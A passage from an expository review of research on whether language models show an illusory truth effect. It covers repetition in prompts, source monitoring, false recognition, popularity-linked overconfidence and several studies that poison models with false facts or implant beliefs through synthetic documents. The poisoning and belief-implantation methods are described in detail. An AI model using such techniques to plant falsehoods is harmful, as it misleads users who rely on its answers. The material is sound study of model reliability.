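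Another possible cause is the model's own earlier behaviour. In the news-feed experiment, the model's replies were still in the conversation when it rated the claims. In one example from Bouleimen and colleagues, the repeated claim was that a few women can see more colours than other people. The model ignored it three times, reshared it twice and then rated it 5, or "possibly true". A model may rate a claim higher to stay consistent with having reshared it. Comparing claims it reshared with claims it ignored wouldn't settle this, because a model may reshare claims it already finds plausible. A better test would insert the replies at random.

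Copying could have affected the GPT-3 experiment too, since the second prompt listed the model's earlier ratings. A model that partly carried over a number from another scale would pull high ratings down and low ratings up. This fits the negative tilts, which appeared on all four scales when the scale changed between rounds and vanished when the scale stayed the same. Copying explains the rise in truth ratings less well. Suppose 18% of each new rating came from the earlier number, and this number was unrelated to how true the statement seemed. Even if every earlier rating had been a 6, a truth rating at the midpoint of 3.5 would rise by only 0.18 × 2.5, or 0.45, which is less than the 0.54 the researchers found.

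Something like fluency could still influence the model's ratings. Griffin and colleagues suggest that a network's internal activity probably carries some cue that a statement has appeared before, and that this cue could make the model more likely to apply the word "true". They also consider that, in everyday use, "true" may partly mean the sort of thing one has heard before. Ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict higher ratings for repeated claims.

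### Studies that measured something else

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how a long stretch of added text affects a model's beliefs, which can be mistaken for evidence about repetition. The researchers compared what a model said or did before and after the added text. They counted a changed answer to a question about its beliefs, or a changed choice of action, as a shift in belief. In some conditions another agent tried to persuade the model, and in others the model read or did research without any such attempt.

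Bouleimen and colleagues note that this work found a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion, whereas they found no effect of repetition on GPT-5-nano. The results don't conflict, because ten rounds of discussion supply new arguments, which may give a model good reason to change its answer. To measure the effect of repetition, an experiment has to keep the content the same and change only how often it appears.

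A closer comparison is an experiment by Alina Fastowski and Gjergji Kasneci, which Bouleimen and colleagues also discuss. Fastowski and Kasneci repeatedly put incorrect information into prompts and found that Llama-2-13b soon answered less accurately, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o lost little accuracy. As in the news-feed experiment, the effect varied greatly between models. But this experiment measured accuracy rather than truth ratings, and a model can give more wrong answers because it is following the prompt.

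*CogBias* lists 11 categories of bias and places the illusory truth effect under "familiarity and fluency", but the benchmark doesn't test that category directly. It groups the categories into four families and represents each family with one existing data set. For the family that contains illusory truth, the model picks the better of two answers to the same question, then picks again with the answers in the opposite order. It counts as biased if it picks the answer in the same position both times.

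GPT-4o-mini did this in 30% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B in 56% and Qwen2.5-72B in 66%. These figures show that irrelevant features of a prompt can strongly affect a model's judgement. They don't show whether repeating a claim makes it seem truer, because the test didn't collect truth ratings for repeated claims.

### Telling generated words from words in the prompt

A model that can distinguish its own words from a user's has a basic form of source monitoring. Psychologists call the equivalent ability in people reality monitoring. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested for this ability in six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. Sometimes the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second, and sometimes it received only the first word and had to supply a second. It then had to identify whether the second word had come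 from outside or from itself.

| When the question came | Right about generated words | Right about words it read |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after each pair | 100% | From about half to 100%, depending on the model and format |
| After a block of pairs, without feedback | 38% | 76% |
| After a block of pairs, with feedback on each answer | 57% | 57% |

The perfect scores in the first row are weak evidence of memory. The conversation still contained the incomplete pair and the model's own reply when the model was questioned, so it could work out the source from the text. A person with a transcript could do the same without remembering the conversation. The models also tended to answer that they had generated a word, and a model that always gave this answer would score 100% on generated words.

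Errors on words that the models had read often began with a copying mistake. If a model replaced the word in the prompt with one of its own, it was much more likely to get the source wrong. When it copied the word correctly, even the weakest model had a predicted accuracy of about 91%. Some of the apparent failure to track sources is therefore a failure to read the prompt accurately.

In the second experiment, each model completed 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about the words' sources. Without feedback, the models correctly attributed 76% of the words they had read to an outside source, but they also attributed 62% of the words they had generated to one. Most models barely distinguished the two, and their accuracy on outside words came largely from a bias toward that answer. One version of Gemma misattributed every generated word in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 70B performed far better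 than the other models.

Ranjan and colleagues compare this delay to the gap between study and test in human experiments, but the comparison is loose because the models were still in the same conversation. Their errors therefore suggest that a model can fail to use information about a source even when that information is in its prompt. The researchers left the maximum prompt length at the software's default, however, so the longest conversations may have lost some early turns. Long-term source memory is a harder problem, because a model has no transcript to search for the source of a fact it learned in training.

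Feedback helped the models recognise their own words but made copying mistakes more common. It also led Gemma 3 12B to give systematically reversed answers, calling its own words external and the user's words its own. After the delay, the models' confidence did not predict whether their answers were right. People in a related experiment were also as sure of their wrong answers about imagined words as of their right ones.

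### Recognising what was on a list

Models make a different kind of error when they have to say whether something appeared earlier at all. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 pairs, each linking an invented object to an invented location. The model then judged whether each of 1,960 pairs had been on the list. Half had, and the rest were new combinations of the same objects and locations. Some items had appeared in only one pair and others in as many as 20. The researchers repeated the test five times with new lists.

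| Pairs in which each item had appeared | Old pairs called old | New combinations called old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 52.5% |

When items had appeared in many pairs, the model accepted about half of the new combinations as old, even though it almost always recognised the real ones. Cao and colleagues also measured how strongly it favoured each answer, using the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "old" to the probability of "new". For new combinations, this averaged about −4.7 when each item had appeared once, or odds of about 110 to 1 in favour of "new". It rose to about 0, or even odds, when each item had appeared 20 times.

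These errors resemble those of a person who relies on familiarity when recollection would give the right answer. A new combination has familiar parts, and only the exact pairing shows that it is new. A language model's attention mechanism could produce such errors because it compares the current words with all the earlier ones and blends information from those that match best. A new pair made of common items partly matches many lines of the list, and together these partial matches may wrongly indicate that the pair was there.

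The model also made more errors as the test went on, accepting 13% of new combinations in the first part and 65% in the last, while still recognising old pairs. Each question lengthened the prompt, so a longer prompt seems to have had much the same effect as more frequent items. By contrast, repeating one fact up to four extra times in a shorter list did not noticeably harm recognition of the others.

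Cao and colleagues also tried a standard test of false memory. People who study words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 11.4% of these related words, compared with 5.3% of other new words. People show a difference in the same direction, but the test used only eight lists of related words, and the two smaller models in the study, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every related word. GPT-4.1 made far more errors on new combinations of listed items than on related words.

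## Repeated falsehoods and source labels in model training

Training resembles the way people absorb a myth over many years more closely than prompting does, because the model no longer has the original text when it answers. Researchers can also control how often a claim appears during training and which source it seems to come from.

### Recognition and recall after a few exposures

An early study, *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023), measured what models remember after seeing a sentence one, two or three times. Orhan used 19 models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Orhan trained each model on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in its original training data, then gave it two tests borrowed from psychology.

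The recognition test paired each studied sentence with a new one and compared the model's loss on the two. Loss is lower for sentences the model predicts better. The model scored a point whenever its loss was lower on the studied sentence. In the recall test, the model received the first half of a studied sentence and had to complete it.

After a single exposure, nearly all the models had very high recognition scores, even when the foil differed from the studied sentence by only one synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". After one exposure to strings of random words, the models preferred those strings to ordinary sentences they had not seen. Recall was poor after one exposure, and most models needed three exposures to complete ordinary sentences almost perfectly.

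Orhan then continued to train one of the models, GPT-J, on sentences from news articles. Its recall of the original sentences dropped steeply within about ten updates and then declined slowly, while its recognition of ordinary sentences declined much less over 100,000 updates. A familiarity signal can therefore remain after the model has lost the ability to reproduce the text that caused it.

This resembles the gap between familiarity and recollection in people, but it doesn't require two kinds of memory. Choosing between two sentences is easier than producing half of one word for word, so a single memory trace could become too weak for recall but still be strong enough for recognition. Orhan also did the comparing, and didn't ask the models whether they had seen a sentence before or whether it was true.

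### Training a model out of a fact

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained models on falsehoods that contradict well-known facts. Following Fazio and colleagues, they took facts from published norms of general knowledge and added some from fields such as chemistry and mathematics. They paired each true answer with a plausible false one, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal, and produced texts containing each answer in styles such as news stories, encyclopedias and forum posts. In one of the false texts, hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck.

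The training experiments used 52 of these facts and four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained only on these texts for about 12,000 steps of four texts each, or roughly 900 texts per fact. The researchers varied the share of texts that gave the false answer.

| Share of false texts | Answers that matched the falsehood | Average final preference in the 3B model |
|---|---|---|
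| 0.1 | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 0.5 | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | Above 55% | −4.5 |
| 1.0 | Above 55% | −7.3 |

The last column compares the model's final-layer scores for the first token of each answer. A positive number means that the true token was more probable, and −1.5 means that the false token was about 4.5 times as probable as the true one. The paper's abstract reports that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" flipped over 55% of responses. This obscures the result for a share of 0.5, where only about 30% of answers were false.

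Another 25–35% of answers typically matched neither version. Without these, the rates look much like the frequencies in the training texts. With a share of 0.1, the 3B model gave the false answer 8% of the time and the true answer 64%, so about 11% of its definite answers were false. Across the models, that figure was between 36% and 51% for a share of 0.5, and roughly three quarters or more for 0.9. A model that only learned how often each answer appeared would produce similar rates.

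During training, models kept a stable preference over many checkpoints and then switched quickly to the falsehood. When all the texts were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or some 80 texts per fact. In Hassan and Barber's experiments with people, by contrast, the first reading had by far the largest effect. The scoring may explain some of the abruptness of the models' switch, because even a preference that declines steadily changes from "correct" to "wrong" at a single point.

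Churina and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the network the change occurs. This technique converts the hidden state at each layer into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last. After training, one model still favoured "cheetah" over "tiger" through roughly its first 26 layers, then switched sharply to "tiger" in the last ten. On average over the 52 questions, however, the middle layers favoured neither answer, even early in training, and only the late reversal was consistent. The cheetah example is therefore weak evidence that the model kept the fact and lost only the ability to state it.

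The researchers could partly undo the damage by patching. They ran the same question through a clean model and the poisoned one, then copied the clean model's hidden state at the end of the question into one layer of the poisoned model. This restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best in the late layers and less well when the preference for the falsehood was strong. But patching a late layer doesn't show where a fact is stored, because the hidden state there is nearly the answer already, so copying it is close to copying the clean model's reply.

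The training also reduced the models' general performance, although the abstract describes it as intact. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the 7B model's score fell from 0.58 to between 0.31 and 0.37, and the 3B model's from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41. Churina and colleagues attribute the drop to the false content. Yet a 3B model they trained the same way on texts without falsehoods eventually lost 0.15 to 0.17, about as much as the 3B models trained on falsehoods. Much of the drop may therefore come from training on such a narrow set of texts.

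### Is this an illusory truth effect?

*Layer of Truth* cites the illusory truth effect as its inspiration, and says that it means this as "motivation, not equivalence". The caution is justified, mainly because of how the study defines belief:

belief = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A negative value counts as belief in the falsehood. But training on the false texts works by raising the probability of the false answer, so the second term goes up almost by definition. The measure cannot distinguish a model that treats "tiger" as true from one that has only learned to predict the word "tiger" in that place.

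Some of the models' other answers suggest that training changed more than their wording. After training, a model also gave the false answer about hockey in a true-or-false question. Early in training, another model justified the false claim that helium has atomic number 4 by explaining that it has four protons. Later in training, models still gave the false answers but often could no longer explain them. For example, one still gave Marseille as the capital of France, but then began asking for travel tips, as in a forum post.

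The design also differs from that of a typical experiment on people, in which participants read that the capybara is the largest marsupial but don't also read the same sentence many times with the correct answer. Here every text supplied one of two competing answers, so each repetition of the falsehood also lowered the probability the model gave to the truth. The false texts also asserted their claims, so a model that accepted them may only have learned from testimony.

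### How deeply models hold implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding definition of belief. They tested whether a model applies an implanted fact in related tasks, whether it keeps asserting the fact when challenged, and whether its hidden states represent the fact in the same way as real knowledge. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than any in *Layer of Truth*.

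They implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news events to "egregious" claims such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

- Prompting placed the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts that another model had written.
- Direct weight editing used a technique called AlphaEdit to change the association between a subject and an attribute, without ordinary training.
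- Synthetic document training used 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model applied it, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Prompted models and models trained on documents mostly used the false fact in such tasks, while directly edited models mostly did not.

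The two successful methods, prompting and training on documents, differed when the model was challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning didn't make models give up the claim either. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rarely changed sides partway through its reasoning.

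Models' belief in egregiously false claims was less robust. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to find errors in a text. If belief means a consistent pattern of answers, this model only partly believed the law.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states for ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probes tended to classify the falsehood as true and the original fact as false, except for the egregious claims. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its summary of the research that such errors suggest genuine belief, while a probe that still identifies the falsehood suggests that the model "knows" better. This interpretation assumes that the probe detects truth rather than something that usually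 accompanies it.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained what they call adversarial probes on examples that included implanted facts. Each probe then had to classify a fact from a topic it had not seen. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five claims about slightly earlier events.

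So document training left some trace that separated most falsehoods from real knowledge, but that trace is not necessarily disbelief. One probe relied partly on features related to how normal a text was, and it may have picked up on the unusually high number of words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

### Prominence and disclaimers

In some additional experiments, which bear more directly on the difference between familiarity and belief, Slocum and colleagues told models that their recent training had included some false information and asked what it was. Models trained only on synthetic documents sometimes named the implanted fact, but they named it about as often when asked what true information they had recently learned. The topic had become prominent, but its prominence did not indicate whether the claim was true.

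The researchers reduced one kind of familiarity signal, how readily the model mentioned the claim, without much effect on its belief in the claim. They mixed web pages into the training data and put a fixed marker at the start of each synthetic document, which trained the model to mention the topic mainly after that marker.

Their test of disclaimers is perhaps the closest equivalent in training to an illusory truth experiment. They began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. Another version also listed which parts were wrong. These warnings weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers showed the model such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily identified it as untrustworthy. Ye and colleagues found that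 people who see a cue that a statement is false do better on average.

The comparison with people is still loose. A participant in a psychology experiment typically reads one labelled sentence, whereas the model trained on thousands of documents that argued for the claim after the disclaimer. The training procedure also rewards predicting those arguments regardless of the disclaimer. The researchers did prevent the false beliefs entirely by training the model on conversations in which its instructions called the facts false and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model answered correctly. They suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role, separate from its ordinary answers.

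The higher the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice test, the more deeply training tended to implant the claim. This probability explained about 60% of the variation on most measures, and the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. Most claims were implanted with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though more documents helped with the egregiously false ones.

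A later experiment combined training with prompting. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating the fact, so that the model would learn to accept whatever the tag contained. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on new false facts in 86% of simple questions without mentioning the tag. When challenged, it abandoned false facts more easily than models trained on a single fact. Its hidden states showed few signs of words such as "false" or "wrong", which appeared in the original model's hidden states.

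The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing its prompt, and its scores for belief rose on several tests. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because a model can learn the behaviour that a test counts as belief.

### Learning which sources to trust

The disclaimers stated outright that a document was false. A model could also learn which sources tend to agree with the rest of its training data. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested this with GPT-3 and two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unlabelled descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other.

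The reliability of TechNews was the share of these unlabelled descriptions that agreed with it, and the rest agreed with BusinessNews. The researchers then asked the model what the remaining 20 chatbots did, for which it had seen only the two conflicting reports.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 50% reliability, neither outlet deserved more trust, so the 60% is a baseline that may include a slight preference for TechNews. At 75% reliability, the model already followed TechNews nearly all the time. This means it had applied each outlet's record to chatbots for which it had no independent evidence. However, the test only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tested whether the model would behave as the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

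Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used random strings as source labels, so the labels themselves gave no hint of reliability. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each preceded by one of two strings. The model also trained on questions and answers about the aliases, which agreed with the definitions marked by the first string and contradicted those marked by the second.

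In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions that could confirm or contradict them. It later answered questions about these aliases more accurately when their definitions had included the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The model had learned to rely more on one source before it had any evidence about the new claims.

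The training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition. They would therefore have scored as about equally familiar on a recognition test like Orhan's, although the model relied on one kind more than the other. This is some of the clearest evidence that, after training, a model can accept one statement more than another even when it has been equally exposed to both.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the strings predicted whether a definition was true. The strings made no difference when they were unrelated to accuracy. When they predicted it 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions from the usually reliable source than on true ones from the usually unreliable source, even though it had trained on answers that showed which were true. A source's good record can therefore lead a model to rely on its occasional errors.

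The effect seems to arise during learning. A probe of the model's hidden states could not identify which string had accompanied an alias, at least with the usual word order, so the model probably did not look up the source when it answered. People, by contrast, benefit from a warning mainly when they can remember it. Training updates from reliable definitions pointed more nearly the same way as updates from the matching questions and answers, so learning such a definition also improved the model's answers. This is one possible explanation of the effect, though the researchers don't regard it as complete.

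Both experiments define reliability as agreement with other training text, which is not the same as truth. *Formality is Favored* (2024) proposes that models come to prefer newspapers and scientific reports because such texts tend to agree with the rest of the data, and tests this idea with artificial sources that agree with other texts to different degrees. But conspiracy theorists can also agree with one another, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread, consistent support for a common misunderstanding could teach a model to trust the wrong sources.

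Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM-2 on claims that fact-checkers had examined. As the model's size increased, its agreement with trusted publishers rose from near chance to as much as 80%, with true and false claims weighted equally. Larger models may have learned to trust better publishers, or they may just know more facts, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

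Slocum and colleagues attributed the false claims in their training documents to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular, and the choice of source made no clear difference to how well Llama 3.3 70B absorbed the claims. Unlike the models in the two experiments with artificial sources, Llama had no recent record of these sources being right or wrong, and every document supported the same claim. A source's credibility may matter more when sources conflict.

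A model could also judge a source correctly but fail to apply that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that separates this failure from misjudging the source. The disclaimer experiment looks like a failure to apply a judgement, because the model could recognise an untrustworthy document but learned from it anyway. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports a similar effect for text in a prompt, where instructions to consider credibility weakened a bias towards repeated information but did not remove it.

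## Popularity, confidence and error in model answers

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can still estimate how often a name or fact appeared in it, then check whether the estimate predicts the model's accuracy and confidence. This method can cover thousands of facts with little effort. But because the researchers don't control how often the model saw each name or fact, they can't show that this frequency caused an error.

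### Estimating what a model has read

Researchers estimate exposure to a subject by counting the Wikipedia language editions that have a page on it, the page's views, or the statements about it in Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. For a pair of names, they use the co-occurrence count, which is the number of Wikipedia pages that mention both. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the log-probability that 22 models gave to each name.

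Popularity with people is only a rough guide to frequency in text. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other named things. Their score, NameRank, gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that a model could not have guessed. A website that tracked US visa appointments had a peak audience of nearly a million, but only 39% of the models recognised it. Its users had told each other what the site did without spreading its name. Among 603 researchers, citation counts explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition.

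A bigger problem is that popular subjects also have more true statements written about them. A model trained on many pages about a director becomes familiar with the name, but it also learns from those pages which films the director made. A count of pages about a subject also doesn't show how many of them repeat a particular falsehood.

Popularity can therefore predict both accuracy and overconfidence. Suppose that two models each answer 2,000 questions, and that each gives the same confidence to every answer in a group. These numbers are invented:

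| Popularity of the answer | Answers | Accuracy of both models | Confidence of model A | Confidence of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| High | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 90% |

Both models are right more often when the answer is popular, and both are more confident in popular wrong answers than in obscure wrong ones. Yet model A is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, while model B is overconfident by 5 points on obscure answers and 20 on popular ones. So a link between popularity and confidence among wrong answers doesn't by itself show that popularity makes a model overconfident.

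### Early evidence from myths and inferences

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It tests for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

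Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. This may be partly because small models said less, since Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which gave no credit for evasion. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions wasn't the problem.

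The 58% is not an error rate for everyday questions, because Lin and colleagues tested many of their questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. They also had no counts of how often each myth appeared in the training data, so the link to frequency is an inference from the pattern of errors.

The finding about size mostly describes models trained only to predict text. Lin and colleagues report that models released soon afterwards, including one that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, did better but still scored well below humans. A high score today would be harder to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and could be in a model's training data. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of question-and-answer benchmarks.

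In another early study, *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could tell if a premise implies a conclusion. They replaced the original premises with random ones that mentioned the same people or things. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply that he is a politician from Texas. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to accept such an inference when they classified the conclusion as "attested", or present in their training text.

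McKenna and colleagues could not search the training text, so they measured attestation by asking each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. Their result shows that models were more likely to accept an inference when they already judged its conclusion true, whether that judgement came from knowledge or from repetition alone.

Their other experiments come closer to testing familiarity. GPT-3.5 accepted 92% of valid inferences with the original names, 67% after the researchers swapped in rare names, and 55% after they swapped in common ones, so it missed more valid inferences when the new names were familiar. The models also tended to accept an inference when the premise used rarer wording than the conclusion. This shortcut often works because rare words tend to be specific, and specific words often imply more general ones, as "sprint" implies "run". When the names were hidden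 and the premises were random, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference if the premise had the rarer wording.

These models are several generations old, and the figures may not hold for current ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still uses the idea, formalising it as a "shortcut" that arises when the prompt supports one answer but a different pairing was more frequent in training.

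### Confidence in popular wrong answers

A model may name the wrong director for a film because the film is famous, because the person it names is famous, or because that person produced the film and the two names often appear together. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured these three kinds of popularity separately. They asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-32B, about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured the popularity of a single name using Wikipedia's language editions, and the popularity of a pairing by counting the Wikipedia pages that mention both names. They defined confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

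The table shows how strongly each kind of popularity was associated with confidence in wrong answers. Each figure is a rank correlation with the other two kinds held constant, and the ranges cover the models tested.

| Kind of popularity | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Answer the model gave | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
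| Pairing of the two | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

For films and songs, the pairing was the most consistent predictor, although the popularity of the answer mattered slightly more for the four Qwen models on films. For basketball, the pairing had almost no relation to confidence, perhaps because players and their birthplaces rarely appear together on Wikipedia. The pattern was no weaker in the larger Qwen2.5 models. These correlations alone don't establish overconfidence, as the example of the two imaginary models shows. Better evidence is that the models' average confidence was far above their accuracy in most cases. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, was right on 44% of the films, but its average confidence was 88%.

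Ni and colleagues also report that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones. If popularity played no part, we might expect the wrong answer to be the more popular one about half the time. For the five models other than GPT-3.5, the rate was close to that for films (48–64%) and songs (44–60%), but clearly higher for basketball (69–79%). However, when a model lacks information about a player's birthplace, a large city is a reasonable guess because more people are born there. Such a guess relies on base rates and need not involve mistaking familiarity for truth.

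### Using popularity to correct confidence

Ni and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right, using the model's confidence and the popularity measures. They measured calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The imaginary model B has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.125.

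With all three kinds of popularity, the average ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050, and average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. However, most of this improvement did not need popularity, as a comparison with a network that saw only the original confidence shows:

| Inputs | ECE | Chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one | Answers correctly sorted into right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
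| Original confidence, no network | 0.356 | 0.839 | 77.1% |
| Confidence only | 0.052 | 0.840 | 77.1% |
| Confidence and pairing | 0.050 | 0.877 | 82.6% |

The models were consistently overconfident, which a network can correct by scaling their confidence down. The pairing count helped in a different way, by making it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Counting the Wikipedia pages that mention both the film and the named director may have helped partly by acting as a fact check. A correct director typically appeared with the film on 9 to 24 pages, depending on the model, while a wrong one appeared with it on two at most. If no page mentions both names, that person probably didn't direct the film. When Ni and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia figures with the models' own estimates of popularity, the share of answers sorted correctly rose only to 79.0%, compared with 83.7% for all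 three Wikipedia-based measures. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence for the value of consulting an encyclopedia than for the value of familiarity inside the model.

### Popular options in multiple-choice tests

In August 2026, Abdallah and colleagues went beyond correlation by varying the popularity of the wrong options while keeping the question and the right answer the same. For each of 12,210 questions, they had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers and ranked these by Wikipedia page views. One version of the test used only wrong options more popular than the right answer, and another used only less popular ones.

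The researchers report that models' confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whatever the popularity of the option they chose, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. The study's design produces most of this fall, so it is weak evidence of severe overconfidence about famous names. According to an appendix, the figures come from the version in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so the most popular option is always wrong. The researchers also scaled popularity within each question so that the most popular option always scored 1, and they counted any score above 0.7 as high.

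Suppose the wrong options have popularity scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and the right one 0.3. A model that picked at random would be wrong every time it picked a highly popular option, so the near-zero accuracy can't show that popularity attracted the model. The flat confidence is, if anything, evidence against a simple familiarity effect, which should make models surer of famous names. Accuracy also doesn't decline steadily in the appendix's more detailed breakdown, where it was highest, at 0.57, for choices of medium popularity.

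The same problem affects the finding that 99.8% of errors in this version went to an option more popular than the correct one, because nearly every wrong option was more popular. It also affects the test of the researchers' proposed remedy, which lowers the scores of popular options. The remedy raised average accuracy in this version from 44% to 76%, but a rule that always chose the least popular option would get nearly every question right.

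A fairer test is whether models get fewer questions right when the wrong options are popular.

| Model and questions | Random wrong options | All more popular than the answer | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 open models, all questions | 42.5% | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, one set of 874 questions | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, same set | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
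| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same set | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The popularity of the wrong options made almost no difference on average for the open models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some popular options had little to do with the question and were easy to rule out, which could hide a real popularity effect. The two commercial models, which newer ones have since replaced, scored about nine points lower when the wrong options were popular than when they were obscure. This is the study's best evidence for a popularity effect, although GPT-4o also rated the popular options as slightly more plausible, which could explain some of the loss.

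The researchers also tried to rule out ignorance as the cause. Five models first answered questions without options. The models were then given the questions they had got right, with options that included popular wrong answers, and chose correctly only 52% of the time. Models can evidently fail to use a fact they had just produced, much like people in the experiments on knowledge neglect. But without the same test using unpopular wrong answers, we can't tell whether popularity caused the errors.

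In a further version, the right answer was "none of the above". Models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. The other two options, both obscure names, must have received the remaining 55%, or about 28% each on average. Models therefore chose the famous name only moderately more often than an obscure one, and their larger failure was that they rarely rejected all three. How often they did so varied greatly between models. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose "none of the above" 69% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 3%.

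### When models can leave things out

A model that writes freely can leave out what it doesn't know, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow. Giordano and Razniewski asked models to list every fact they knew about a subject, and to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. They then compared the lists with Wikipedia and other web pages to measure precision, the share of a model's statements that the pages support, and recall, the share of the pages' facts that the model's list covers. They grouped 600 subjects by the number of statements about each in Wikidata.

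| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
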